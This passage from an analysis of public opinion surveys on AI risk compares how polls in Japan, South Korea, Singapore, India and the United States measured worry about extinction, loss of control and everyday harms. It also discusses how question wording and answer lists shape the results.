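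The age breakdown is also evidence against AI use as the main cause, because nervousness rose at least as much among older people, who generally use AI least. Averaged across countries, 38% of people aged 50 to 74 were nervous in late 2021, and 52% of baby boomers were in 2023. Among people under 35, 40% were nervous in late 2021, and in 2023 the figures were 51% for Generation Z and 52% for millennials. The rise was also about the same among people with and without jobs. News coverage could explain this pattern, since it reaches people who have never used a chatbot.

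## Surveys that ask directly about loss of control and extinction

In October 2023, Deltapoll asked people in nine countries whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. South Koreans were the most likely to agree, at 56%, and Germans the least likely, at 40%. In the same survey, more South Koreans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite.

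### Deltapoll's results in nine countries

Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each country online between 9 and 13 October and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

On several questions, the summary by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation names only the highest and lowest countries, and the other results are in separate data tables. The table below therefore gives some percentages as the range in which they must lie. The American figures on testing and the safety institute come from GovAI. "Took no side" includes both people who neither agreed nor disagreed and people who didn't know.

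| Deltapoll, October 2023 | Japan | Singapore | South Korea | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the extinction statement | 40–56 | 40–56 | 56 | 40 | 40–56 |
| Disagreed | 13 or less | 13 or less | 13 or less | 13 or less | 13 or less |
| Took no side | 31–60 | 31–60 | 31–44 | 47–60 | 31–60 |
| Agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI | 59 | 76 | 59–76 | 59–76 | 73 |
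| Supported a government-backed AI safety institute | 51 | 51–65 | 51–65 | 51–65 | 52 |
| Most common view of AI | More risks | More benefits | More benefits | More risks | More risks |

If the samples were random, the margin of error on the difference between South Korea and Germany would be 4 points, so chance can't explain the 16-point gap. South Korea's first place is less certain, because the next country could have been only a point or two behind.

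In both Japan and Singapore, people who agreed with the statement outnumbered those who disagreed by at least three to one (40 to 13). Many people in every country took no side. At least 47% of Germans took no side, compared with at most 44% of South Koreans, so some of the gap between the two countries came from Germans who were undecided or indifferent rather than opposed.

A general tendency to agree with statements does not explain South Korea's lead well. If it did, South Koreans should also have led on the two safety proposals, but the UK and Singapore tied for first on independent testing, and Italy came first on the safety institute, with 65%. Japan came last on both. Japanese respondents often hesitate to agree with survey statements, so these results may understate their support.

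Deltapoll's result for Japan also differs from what Ipsos found a few months earlier. When Deltapoll asked people to weigh AI's potential risks against its potential benefits, the largest group in Japan saw more risks. Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a single favourable statement, that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% of Japanese respondents did.

### Losing control, cyberattacks and biological weapons

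Deltapoll also asked how worried people were about humans losing control of AI, AI being used for cyberattacks, and AI helping someone design biological weapons. In nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these dangers. The Centre's summary doesn't name the exceptions, so they could include one or more of the three Asian countries.

GovAI gives figures for two of the Western countries. In the United States, 63% of respondents were fairly or very worried about losing control of AI, 69% about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and 68% about biological weapons. The British figures were almost the same, at 61%, 70% and 67%.

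No more than 56% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, so at least 7% were worried about losing control of AI without agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have expected a disaster that humanity would survive, or thought other problems were more urgent.

GovAI points out that questions about worry rarely make clear whether people are worried because they think something is likely, or are only saying how worried they would be if it happened. A person who thinks an AI-designed plague is almost impossible could still say "very worried", because a plague would be terrible. The majorities Deltapoll found are therefore better evidence that people take these dangers seriously than that they expect them to happen.

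A public can worry about controlling AI without being very concerned about extinction, as in Germany. GovAI describes a survey that asked almost 15,000 German adults an open-ended question about which AI issues had concerned them most. The most common ethical concern was whether AI can be controlled or needs to be. Yet Germans were the least likely of the nine publics Deltapoll surveyed to support the extinction statement.

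### What agreement with the extinction statement measures

Agreement with the extinction statement shows that people approve of a priority, but not how likely they think extinction is. The wording also makes it easy to agree. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisation wanted a succinct sentence because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Competing executives were all willing to sign it. It mentions no trade-off, such as higher taxes or slower medical progress, and few people want to tell a pollster that preventing human extinction doesn't matter.

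The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation quotes the statement without the words "from AI". If Deltapoll's questionnaire also left them out, some respondents may have been agreeing that the world should prevent extinction from any cause. Most respondents probably understood the statement to be about AI, since the rest of the survey was.

Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret, because the statement makes two claims at once, that extinction from AI deserves attention and that it belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the American think tank Rethink Priorities, examines the reasons people gave for rejecting it. The most common was that other problems mattered more, and many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Such people may still think AI could cause extinction.

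People can also agree that something should be a priority without ranking it highly. In June 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. But in an April survey reported in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war and 8% a pandemic. Many of the people who agreed in June to put AI "alongside" nuclear war must therefore have thought nuclear war was the greater danger.

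Agreement also does not mean that people will act. In 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them.

Replacing "extinction" with a milder term may raise agreement. In early 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) found that 80% of Australians wanted preventing "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. That is 24 points higher than in South Korea, which had the highest agreement of the countries Deltapoll surveyed. But Deltapoll did not survey Australia, so Australians might also have supported the original wording in large numbers.

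### One statement in four American polls

Four pollsters asked Americans about the extinction statement between June and October 2023. The table gives their results in percentages. The first three are from *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), the American part of AI Impacts' catalogue.

| Poll of Americans, 2023 | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June | 55 | 18 |
| Rethink Priorities, June | 59 | 26 |
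| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July | 70 | 11 |
| Deltapoll, October | 40–56 | 13 or less |

Agreement in the first three polls differs by 15 points, almost as much as it does between South Korea and Germany. Differences in who answered may explain some of this gap. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, polled only voters. Rethink Priorities used volunteers from Prolific, a website that supplies people for online studies, and used a statistical model to estimate national opinion from their answers. The answer options and earlier questions could also have affected the results.

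Rethink Priorities asked each person whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, varying which question came first. The wording had little effect on the share in favor, with 59% agreeing and 58% supporting it. The neutral share rose from 12% on the "agree" question to 18% on the "support" question, mostly because fewer people were willing to "oppose" the statement than to "disagree" with it.

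South Korea's 56% is therefore less informative by itself than its position among the nine countries where the same survey ran in the same week. Another pollster might have found 50% or 65% support there, but many of the pollster's choices that changed the South Korean figure would also have changed the figures for Germany and Japan.

### How wording changes answers about the chance of extinction

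American polls from 2023 also show that people give unstable answers when asked how likely extinction is. The results below come from AI Impacts' catalogue and from Rethink Priorities.

| Pollster, 2023 | How Americans answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Chose one of six percentages for the next 100 years | Median 1% |
| YouGov, early April | Said whether they were concerned that AI could cause extinction | 46% concerned, 40% not |
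| Rethink Priorities, April | Chose a phrase, from "not at all likely" upwards | 66% chose "not at all likely" |
| Rethink Priorities, June | Gave their own percentage for extinction by 2100 | Median 15% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July | Rated their concern about a threat to humanity's existence | 43% very or extremely concerned |

Public First's median was 1% and Rethink Priorities' was 15%, although the two firms ran their surveys three months apart and asked about similar periods. Two of Public First's answer options were below 1%, which may have made tiny chances seem like reasonable answers. People who have to produce their own number may find it hard to express a small chance.

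The median of 15% also doesn't show how widely answers varied. According to Rethink Priorities, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of Americans would have said exactly zero. The mean was higher, at 26%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

The same organisation's April and June surveys are also hard to reconcile. In April, 66% of Americans called extinction "not at all likely", but in June half put the chance at 15% or more. If both surveys describe the same public, at least 16% of Americans would have given both answers. The June question covered a longer period, which could explain some of the difference. People may also call something "not at all likely" if they wouldn't bet on it, even if they would put its chance at one in six when asked for a number.

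In *US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, AI Impacts concluded that Americans' true estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15%, because people rated several other dangers as bigger. This assumes that people's answers are consistent with one another. A respondent who has never thought about extinction from AI may not have an estimate to report, in which case the answer depends largely on the format of the question.

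None of these comparisons is a randomised experiment, in which a pollster randomly splits one sample and asks each half a different question, so some of the differences could come from the samples or from news that broke between the polls. But the answers differ so much that it would be unreliable to compare the chance of extinction given by Japanese people in one survey with that given by Americans in another.

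In the Google study, 44% of Americans told Ipsos in autumn 2025 that AI was at least "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity by 2050. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 50 years. Fear may have grown as AI became more capable, but people may also choose "somewhat" more readily than "moderately" because it is a weaker word. Indians, South Koreans, Singaporeans and the Japanese were more likely than Americans to give one of the "likely" answers in the Google study. This comparison is more reliable than the one between the two surveys because everyone answered the same question.

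People are also much more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction when it is on a list. YouGov (2023) found that 17% of British adults picked it as one of the top threats to human survival, up 10 points from before. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people to write down the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters (10%). The order of the causes was similar in both surveys, so the list seems to have affected the percentages more than the ranking.

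### Weapons, hacking and a defence system that escapes control

Deltapoll did not survey India, but Ipsos had asked Indians about several AI threats just before Deltapoll's survey, between 22 September and 6 October 2023. Bricker reports the results for 30 countries. The first four rows of the table show the percentage who were very or somewhat worried about each threat.

| Ipsos, autumn 2023 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | United States | 30-country average |
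|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI weapons, such as drones and robots | 54 | 73 | 67 | 60 | 70 | 69 |
| AI hacking tools that could damage critical infrastructure | 55 | 77 | 77 | 69 | 76 | 74 |
| Deepfakes that spread disinformation | 55 | 78 | 78 | 68 | 74 | 75 |
| AI surveillance that violates privacy | 56 | 77 | 72 | 64 | 74 | 73 |
| Confident in the government's response if an AI defence system broke free of human control | 70 | 60 | 49 | 44 | 46 | 43 |
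| Agree that digital technology will undermine and destroy democratic freedoms | 81 | 65 | 44 | 39 | 61 | 59 |

Singaporeans and South Koreans were about as worried as Americans, while the Japanese were somewhat less worried and Indians much less, but a majority in all four countries was worried about every threat. The item on hacking comes fairly close to catastrophic risk, because attacks on power grids, water supplies and hospitals could kill many people.

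The fifth row comes from one of the few survey questions put to Indians about AI escaping human control. Ipsos asked people to suppose that an AI defence system had broken free, and then to say how confident they were that their government could respond effectively. Indians were the most confident of the 30 publics, and Singaporeans came third. Because the question assumed that control had already failed, the answers don't show how likely respondents thought that was.

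The results from other countries make it doubtful that trusting the government to deal with such dangers generally makes people less worried, though it might have done so in India. Indonesians were the second most confident in their government, at 65%, but they were also the most worried about weapons, deepfakes and surveillance, and tied for the most worried about hacking. In Singapore, 73% were worried about AI weapons and 60% were confident that the government could handle an escaped defence system, so at least 33% were both.

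Indian respondents were the least worried about all four threats, yet the last row shows that they were the most likely to agree that the digital revolution would destroy the world's democratic freedoms (81%), which makes their low worry even stranger. The Japanese were the least likely to agree, at 39%, and South Koreans the second least likely. Indians may fear digital technology for political reasons while worrying little about weapons and hackers. The question format is a simpler explanation. People who agree with statements out of habit would raise the 81%, but they wouldn't necessarily say that they are very or somewhat worried.

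### "A serious threat to society"

India and Singapore ranked very differently in a later survey by the research company Forrester. According to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*, 45% of people in India's big cities believed that AI posed a serious threat to society, compared with 36% in Australia and 28% in Singapore. Forrester surveyed more than 4,500 people, about 1,500 of them in India. If it split the rest equally between Australia and Singapore, the margin of error on the 17-point gap between India and Singapore would be only 3 to 4 points.

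In the Ipsos threat survey, by contrast, Singaporeans had been about 20 points more worried than Indians. In India, Forrester interviewed only people in big cities, while Ipsos also interviewed people in smaller towns, but this can hardly explain the whole reversal. The subject of the questions probably matters more. Ipsos asked about specific threats, and most Singaporeans were worried about each of them. Forrester asked for an overall judgment of AI, and someone can worry about deepfakes without thinking that AI itself is a serious threat to society.

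Indians' ranking as the "most fearful" of the three publics, in Outlook Business' headline, depends partly on how many people in each country knew about AI. In urban India, 95% said they did, compared with 81% in Singapore and 65% in Australia. If only people who knew about AI called it a serious threat, they made up 55% of that group in Australia, 47% in India and 35% in Singapore. Australians would then be the most fearful, and Singaporeans would still be the least.

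Forrester analyst Vasupradha Srinivasan attributed Indian concerns to a partial understanding of how AI learns. But Forrester also reported that knowing more about AI helps people understand its risks, which makes them more concerned about bias and other threats. Both could be true if people become worried after learning a little about AI and stay worried as they learn more.

Many respondents were probably thinking of crime when they answered about a "serious threat to society", although the phrase sounds closer to catastrophe than "nervous about AI products". Online scams that use AI worried people most, and 73% of the Indian respondents and 74% of Singaporeans mentioned them. Forrester's result is therefore evidence that many urban Indians see AI as dangerous, but not that they expect it to kill everyone.

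### AI among the world's other worries in 2026

Public First's poll of 15 countries is the most recent of these surveys. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, slightly more than a third of respondents picked AI as one of their main worries, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries.

AI ranked much lower in a Public First poll in the United States in March 2023. Americans were less worried about AI than about five of six other dangers over the next 50 years. Only 28% saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation, the lowest share for any of the seven dangers. The two polls asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show how much opinion changed. The 2023 poll compared AI with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, while the 2026 poll included everyday political issues such as immigration.

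The most common fears about AI in 2026 were job loss, loss of human control over advanced AI systems, and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media adds that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". If they were answering in their own words, loss of control has become fairly salient.

GZERO Media gives no figures on these fears for Japan, Singapore or India. The fear of losing control could be common in all 15 countries or concentrated in a few. Indians were the third most positive about AI's effect on society, after Nigerians and Vietnamese, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. Japan and Singapore were among the six countries in between. Public First did not poll South Korea, so the newest survey on loss of control has no result for the country that led on the extinction statement.

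Pollsters also use "loss of control" for a much milder concern. EY (2026) found that concern about loss of control was notably higher in Australia and New Zealand than in other markets, and linked this to people's willingness to let AI make decisions for them. Someone who doesn't want an AI assistant to book their holiday might share that concern without ever having thought about a system that nobody can switch off.

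### What Indians have been asked

The Google study is the only known survey from 2024 to 2026 that asked a national sample of Indians about human extinction from AI. Public First's poll covers loss of control in India, but the press account does not give the Indian figures. No known poll on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, included a large Indian sample.

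Larger international surveys don't fill the gap. In July and August 2023, the polling company GlobeScan interviewed 29,565 people in 31 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) compared concern about AI with concern about climate change and found that many people were deeply concerned about both. Like Forrester's result, this result doesn't separate extinction from other concerns.

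The Global Dialogues are a more promising source. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries and invited others to build things with the data in its *Global Dialogues Challenge*. Anyone can use the data, so researchers could look for questions on human control and separate out the Indian answers.

The sample sizes limit what researchers could learn about each country. In one round, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,000 people from around 70 countries, aiming to represent the world. If it had interviewed people in proportion to population, about 180 would have been Indian, giving a margin of error of 7 points for India. That would be enough to show whether most Indians held a view that only a quarter of people elsewhere shared. About 15 people would have been from Japan, six from South Korea and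 perhaps one from Singapore. Researchers could combine several rounds if the organisation had repeated the question, but even ten rounds would include only about 60 South Koreans.

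## Surveys made within each country

In June 2025, 60% of South Koreans told Hankook Research, a Korean polling company, that recent progress in AI made them feel fear. That spring, only 40% had told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous. Domestic surveys can therefore contradict international ones about how worried the public is. They are less useful for measuring concern about extinction, because pollsters in Japan and South Korea mostly gave people lists of everyday risks.

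### Japan: eleven risks from a ministry

Japan's communications ministry surveys the public about AI every year. For 総務省's *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), a chapter of its annual white paper, it asked people aged 15 to 69 whether each of 11 things felt to them like a risk of using AI:

- mistaking realistic fake images, video or audio for the real thing
- poor judgements by AI that harm people's lives or property
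- criminals using AI
- leaks of information that users have typed in
- untrue answers
- answers that only a qualified professional should give
- poor explanations of how AI reached an answer or decision
- content that encourages discrimination
- content that closely resembles someone else's work
- opinions becoming alike because many people use the same AI model
- AI suggestions biasing people's thinking without their noticing

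総務省's *人間の情報行動・情報空間とAI* (2026), a later chapter of the white paper, reports that about 75% of respondents called fakes a risk, the highest share for any item, and 65% said the same of the lowest-ranked item. Harm to life or property and criminal misuse also ranked high.

Harm to life or property is the item on the list closest to catastrophic risk. Respondents could take it to mean a disaster that kills thousands, but they could just as well think of one wrong diagnosis or a bad investment. The list has no item about human extinction or losing control of AI.

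These results suggest a less relaxed Japanese public than the Ipsos AI Monitor does, in which 31% said that AI products made them nervous. They are closer to the Melbourne study, in which 70% of Japanese respondents were at least moderately worried about AI. The ministry's question is easier to say yes to than Ipsos's, since a person can recognise that fake videos are a risk without feeling nervous about them. Even so, at least 65% of respondents recognised each risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Japanese see little danger in AI.

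The ministry also reports that concern about every risk had risen since the previous year, while fewer people answered "don't know". The drop in "don't know" answers explains most of the rise in concern. Averaged across the listed risks, the share who saw a risk rose from 61% to 69%, and "don't know" fell from 21% to 12%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who saw a risk rose only from 77% to 78%. Ipsos's Japanese results for 2025 showed the same pattern, with nervousness rising as people without an opinion formed one.

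The sample gives young people too much weight. The published percentages are consistent with about 206 respondents in each of six age groups, or roughly 1,240 in all, and the national figure for AI use is the simple average of the six groups. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 therefore count for a sixth of the result, although they make up only about 7% of Japanese people aged 15 to 69. This most affects the headline finding that 59% of people had used generative AI, up from 27% a year earlier. The earlier survey left out teenagers, and 92% of those in the new survey had used it. Without them, the new figure is 52%, almost double the earlier one.

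Among Japanese people who had never used a text tool such as ChatGPT, 42% said they had no need for one and 39% said they didn't know how to use one. Only about 10% mentioned leaks, security or safety, so fear of AI doesn't seem to be the main reason they don't use it.

The ministry asked the same questions in the United States, Germany and China, and fakes ranked first among the risks in all three. This suggests that the risk that most people in Japan recognise is an ordinary one that people elsewhere recognise too.

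A low rating on such a list would be harder to interpret than a high one. Tanibe (2026) studied how Japanese citizens see the use of data in AI development and asked separately how likely an event was and how bad it would be for society. Someone who says there is no risk may mean that the event won't happen, or that it wouldn't matter if it did. For example, online shoppers may know that a website records their purchases but not mind because this improves its recommendations. A low rating for extinction would mostly mean that people found it improbable, since hardly anyone thinks it wouldn't matter.

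### What Japanese users notice and what they worry about

In February 2026 the Consumer Commission, a Japanese government body, surveyed people who used generative AI. It first screened 30,001 people aged ten and over, of whom 55% had used generative AI, 29% knew of it but hadn't used it and 16% didn't know of it. It then questioned 1,442 users online, 103 of each sex in each of seven age groups. The science journalist 小岩井 (2026), in *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査*, reported that about 60% were uneasy about the spread of false information, and similar shares were uneasy about privacy and about people becoming worse at thinking and judging.

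Among the same users, 57% said AI had made their lives better and 1.5% said worse, while 46% said it had done them no harm. The most common harm, which 23% reported, was relying on AI too much and spending less time thinking for themselves. Most of the unease about false information must therefore have come from people who did not think AI had made their own lives worse. Asking respondents only how AI had affected them personally would not have revealed this unease.

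Teenagers were the most aware of depending on AI. About 40% of boys and 44% of girls aged 10 to 19 said they now spent less time thinking for themselves, compared with 23% of respondents overall. Each group had 103 people, giving a margin of error of 9 to 10 points, so the difference is too large to be chance. The Consumer Commission counts psychological dependence on chatbots, resembling dependence on another person, among the problems its experts need to discuss.

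*1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026), by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, reports that 25% of respondents believed more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65% did not. The share who believed this was between 29% and 33% in every age group under 60, so people aged 60 and over must have been much less likely to believe it. Jiji found that 31% of respondents used generative AI, well below the ministry's 59%, but the ministry counted anyone who had ever tried it and interviewed nobody over 69.

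False information and leaks were also among the worries reported in a survey of 1,449 adults by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that works on data protection. In *子どもの生成AIサービスの利用について*, 野町 (2026) used the result to argue for more attention to children, who may be less able than adults to check facts and protect their own data.

People who pick "false information" from a list may never have thought of it before seeing the list. The Consumer Commission's survey also collected free comments. Counting how many users mentioned loss of control or human extinction in those comments would give a rough measure of how salient these risks are, at least among people who use AI.

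### South Korea: fear and anticipation in the same people

Hankook Research has surveyed South Koreans about AI since 2020. The latest survey that 이 reported ran from 27 to 30 June 2025. Hankook Research invited 35,245 members of a panel of about 970,000 people by text message and email, and 1,000 completed the questionnaire. It set quotas for region, sex and age. Respondents said how strongly they felt each of six emotions about recent progress in AI. The table gives the percentage who felt each one very much or somewhat.

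| Emotion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 81 | 83 | 82 |
| Anticipation | 77 | 82 | 79 |
| Suspicion | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| Fear | 58 | 61 | 60 |
| Friendliness | 37 | 45 | 47 |
| Hostility | 34 | 36 | 37 |

In 2025, 79% of respondents felt anticipation and 60% felt fear, so at least 39% felt both. This supports Pew's finding from the same year that most South Koreans were equally concerned and excited, although this survey did not offer "equally" as an answer.

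The gap between Hankook's 60% and Ipsos's 40% is more surprising, since the Korean word for fear, *duryeoum*, is stronger than the English "nervous". Part of the gap may be because Hankook asked about the progress of AI, which invites people to think about where the technology is heading, while Ipsos asked about products and services. The answer scale probably matters too. In Hankook's survey, 48% of respondents felt fear "somewhat" and 12% felt it very much. A slightly uneasy person can choose "somewhat" but may not agree with a flat statement that AI makes them nervous.

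Fear rose with age in Hankook's survey, from 46% of people under 30 to 66% of those aged 70 and over, with a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference. Pew found no significant difference between young and old South Koreans in the share who were mainly concerned. The two results are compatible because older people in Hankook's survey were also at least as likely as young people to feel anticipation (86% compared with 78%), so many of them would probably have told Pew that they felt both equally.

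The oldest members of Hankook's web panel may not be typical, though. Of them, 77% said they were interested in AI, whereas only 6% of South Koreans aged 50 and over had told Pew's telephone interviewers they had heard a lot about it.

Hankook also asked what effect AI was having now. For Korean society, 70% said it was good, 23% said neither good nor bad, and 7% said bad. For their own lives, 52% said good and 4% said bad. Of the same 1,000 people, 60% felt fear about AI's progress, so at least 53% felt fear without thinking that AI was harming society at present (60 minus 7). This overlap is more reliable than those calculated by combining different surveys, because both answers come from one sample.

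Six statements about the future followed. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

| AI will... | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| become a new engine of growth for the economy | 74 | 81 |
| benefit humanity | 78 | 78 |
| raise the quality of life | 75 | 76 |
| make invasion of privacy a bigger problem | 71 | 77 |
| widen the gap between rich and poor | 64 | 68 |
| weaken human abilities | 52 | 59 |

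Among South Koreans, agreement rose by more than the margin of error with one positive statement about AI, concerning the economy, and with two negative ones, concerning privacy and human abilities.

Hankook Research's full tables list every question, and none concerns loss of control or extinction. The only statement about humanity as a whole is that AI would benefit it, so respondents who agreed could not add that AI might also destroy humanity. The statement on human abilities concerns people becoming less capable, much like Japanese users' worry that they think less for themselves.

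Only 23% of South Koreans thought their country was preparing well for problems caused by AI, while 27% didn't know and 50% thought it wasn't, down from 60% a year before. A new president had taken office three weeks before the fieldwork, which may have raised confidence. In Pew's survey, a few months before Hankook's, 55% trusted South Korea to regulate AI effectively. Hankook's question began by telling people that AI was causing new problems or would, which may have made them more critical. People can also expect their country to regulate AI well eventually and still think it unprepared now.

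*AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026), a later survey by Hankook (한국리서치), found that 73% of South Koreans in their twenties believed they could tell AI-generated images and video from real ones. According to the report's headline, however, people of every generation were confused when they tried to. People's stated worry about fakes may therefore be a poor guide to how easily they would be fooled.

### Singapore and India

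All the Singaporean figures so far come from international surveys and have not been checked against domestic ones, as the Japanese and South Korean figures have. The Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, and the Singaporean government also poll residents, and their questions may cover risks that the international surveys left out.

For India, three home surveys give figures on jobs. They disagree about how many people are afraid.

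| Indian survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India Today and CVoter, early 2025 | Respondents to a national opinion poll | 60% expect AI to disrupt the job market; 30% say it won't replace jobs |
| Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, 2024 | More than 550 white-collar employees | 60% fear job loss; 53% hope for new jobs |
| Naukri, July 2025 | More than 60,000 job seekers in eight cities | 33% fear job losses |

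The first result comes from the Mood of the Nation, a regular poll by the magazine India Today and the polling company CVoter. Vijai Robotics TechPulse's *Will AI Replace Jobs* (2025), a technology blog post, summarised it. The Indian news site Counterview (2024) reported the second result, and Business Standard's *Ctrl+Alt+Reboot* (2025) reported the third.

Naukri's sample of 60,000 is by far the largest of these, but it comes from a recruitment website whose users are looking for work in big cities. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, 0.4 points, therefore doesn't apply, and surveying 60,000 such people reveals no more about farmers or village shopkeepers than surveying 600 would. The institute's sample is narrower still. Among the employees it surveyed, senior staff were the least likely to fear losing their jobs, and people early or midway through their careers were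 significantly more afraid.

The questions also differ. CVoter reported a prediction about the job market, which a person can make without feeling threatened, while the institute and Naukri reported fear. In the institute's survey, at least 13% both feared job losses and hoped for new jobs (60 plus 53 minus 100), so the two feelings overlap even among office workers.

Business Standard took Naukri's result as a sign that Indians are more optimistic about AI than people elsewhere, but international evidence on jobs suggests the opposite. S&P Global (2026) asked internet users whether they were afraid that AI could someday eliminate their job, and 68% agreed in India, compared with 47% in China and 45% in the United States. The word "someday" and the form of the question both make it easier to agree, but respondents in China and the United States answered the same question. How worried Indians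 appear about their jobs therefore depends on which online Indians the pollster reaches and what it asks them.

None of these Indian figures concerns catastrophic risk, so they can neither support nor contradict any version of the claim that Indians discount the risk of extinction.

### How a missing answer becomes a missing worry

Japan's communications ministry and Hankook Research each gave respondents a fixed list. The table shows which worries the two lists included.

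| Worry | Ministry's list, Japan | Hankook's statements, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images or false answers | Yes | No |
| Privacy or leaks | Yes | Yes |
| Crime using AI | Yes | No |
| AI decisions that harm life or property | Yes | No |
| Weaker human abilities | No | Yes |
| Gap between rich and poor | No | Yes |
| Job losses | No | No |
| Losing control of AI | No | No |
| Human extinction | No | No |

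The row on job losses is the most instructive because other surveys have measured that worry. About three-quarters of South Koreans told Pew in 2026 that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but none of Hankook's six statements mentions job losses. A reader who had only Hankook's results might wrongly conclude that South Koreans thought about privacy, inequality and human abilities but not about work. The same mistake could be made about extinction, and it would be harder to discover because so few other surveys cover the subject.

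Lists on which people tick their main worries can mislead even more. Suppose that losing control of AI is the most common first worry, held by 40% of a public, and that those people care about privacy next. If the pollster offers only privacy, false information and weaker thinking, they will probably tick privacy. The published result would rank privacy high and leave out control. A box marked "other" would help a little, but many people who would have ticked an item won't write it in.

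Adding an item has the opposite effect, as in the British surveys on the causes of extinction, where more people picked AI from a list than named it unprompted. The ministry's format might raise the share further. Every item on its list got between 65% and 75%, a narrow range for things as different as copied artwork and threats to life, which suggests that many respondents call almost anything on the list a risk. If extinction had been listed and scored 70%, that number alone would have meant little, and its rank among the items would have been more informative.

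Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Without the question on survival, Americans would have seemed worried only about misuse. The surveys in Japan and South Korea didn't ask that question, and the American figure can't substitute for the missing answers.

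The lists seem to reflect the work of the organisations that write them. The Consumer Commission deals with consumer problems, and JIPDEC with data. Tokyo's city government repeats a survey of residents to adjust its own AI policies, as 東京都's *都民の AI に関する意識調査* (2026) explains. None of these bodies would be responsible for preventing a global catastrophe, so leaving it off a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean that they consider it impossible or expect the public to.

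The communications ministry could easily close the gap in Japan by adding two items to its list, one on losing control of advanced AI and one on human extinction. It added the item about AI biasing people's thinking in the latest round. Because the ministry repeats the list every year and also uses it in the United States, Germany and China, the results would show how the two risks rank against fakes and crime in all four countries, and a year later whether the ranking had changed.

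## Whether optimism about benefits implies discounting extinction risk

In the Google study, 69% of Indian respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, and 71% thought it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity by 2050. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of respondents gave both answers. That is at least 58% of those who were more excited than concerned. A tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated the 71%, but the overlap is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that people who are excited about AI don't believe it could end in disaster.

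### Who says that Asians are unafraid

Writers who contrast a fearful West with a relaxed East usually discuss fear of AI or robots in general. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* comes closer than most to discussing loss of control. It describes powerful Westerners who worry publicly that robots could rule humans, and raises the possibility that this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian". *The West Fears AI, the East Does Not*, a post on the personal blog Zbigatron, contrasts Asian optimism with the gloom of a 2023 open letter on powerful AI systems. The blogger concedes that "East" and "West" are the wrong labels, because South Americans are optimistic too.

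The academic version of the claim is about acceptance. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a review of psychological research, concludes that Asians accept algorithms more readily than Westerners do. It offers history, religion and exposure to robots as explanations, none of which concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is.

Some of the most prominent recent versions are about China. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) contrasts optimism among Chinese policymakers and the public with Western worries about jobs or "humanity in general". Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford HAI's finding that more than 85% of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. It questions what such figures mean, arguing that optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who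 lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who hurries to learn AI for fear of losing their job would look like an enthusiast in most polls.

Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite Chinese students found that they were optimistic about AI and rated it the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But Americans also put AI last among five specific threats in Elsey and Moss's *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). A low ranking for AI is therefore not unique to China, and these results are not evidence of opinion in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India.

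The best case for applying the claim to those four countries combines several survey results. Most of the Indians and South Koreans Ipsos surveyed were excited about AI products, and few of those Poushter and colleagues surveyed were mainly concerned about AI. Most Indians were willing to trust AI systems, and most Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI. When Kelley and colleagues asked an open question in 2019, few Indians or South Koreans expressed worry. Any one of these results could mislead, but a public that seriously expected AI to kill everyone would be unlikely to produce all of them.

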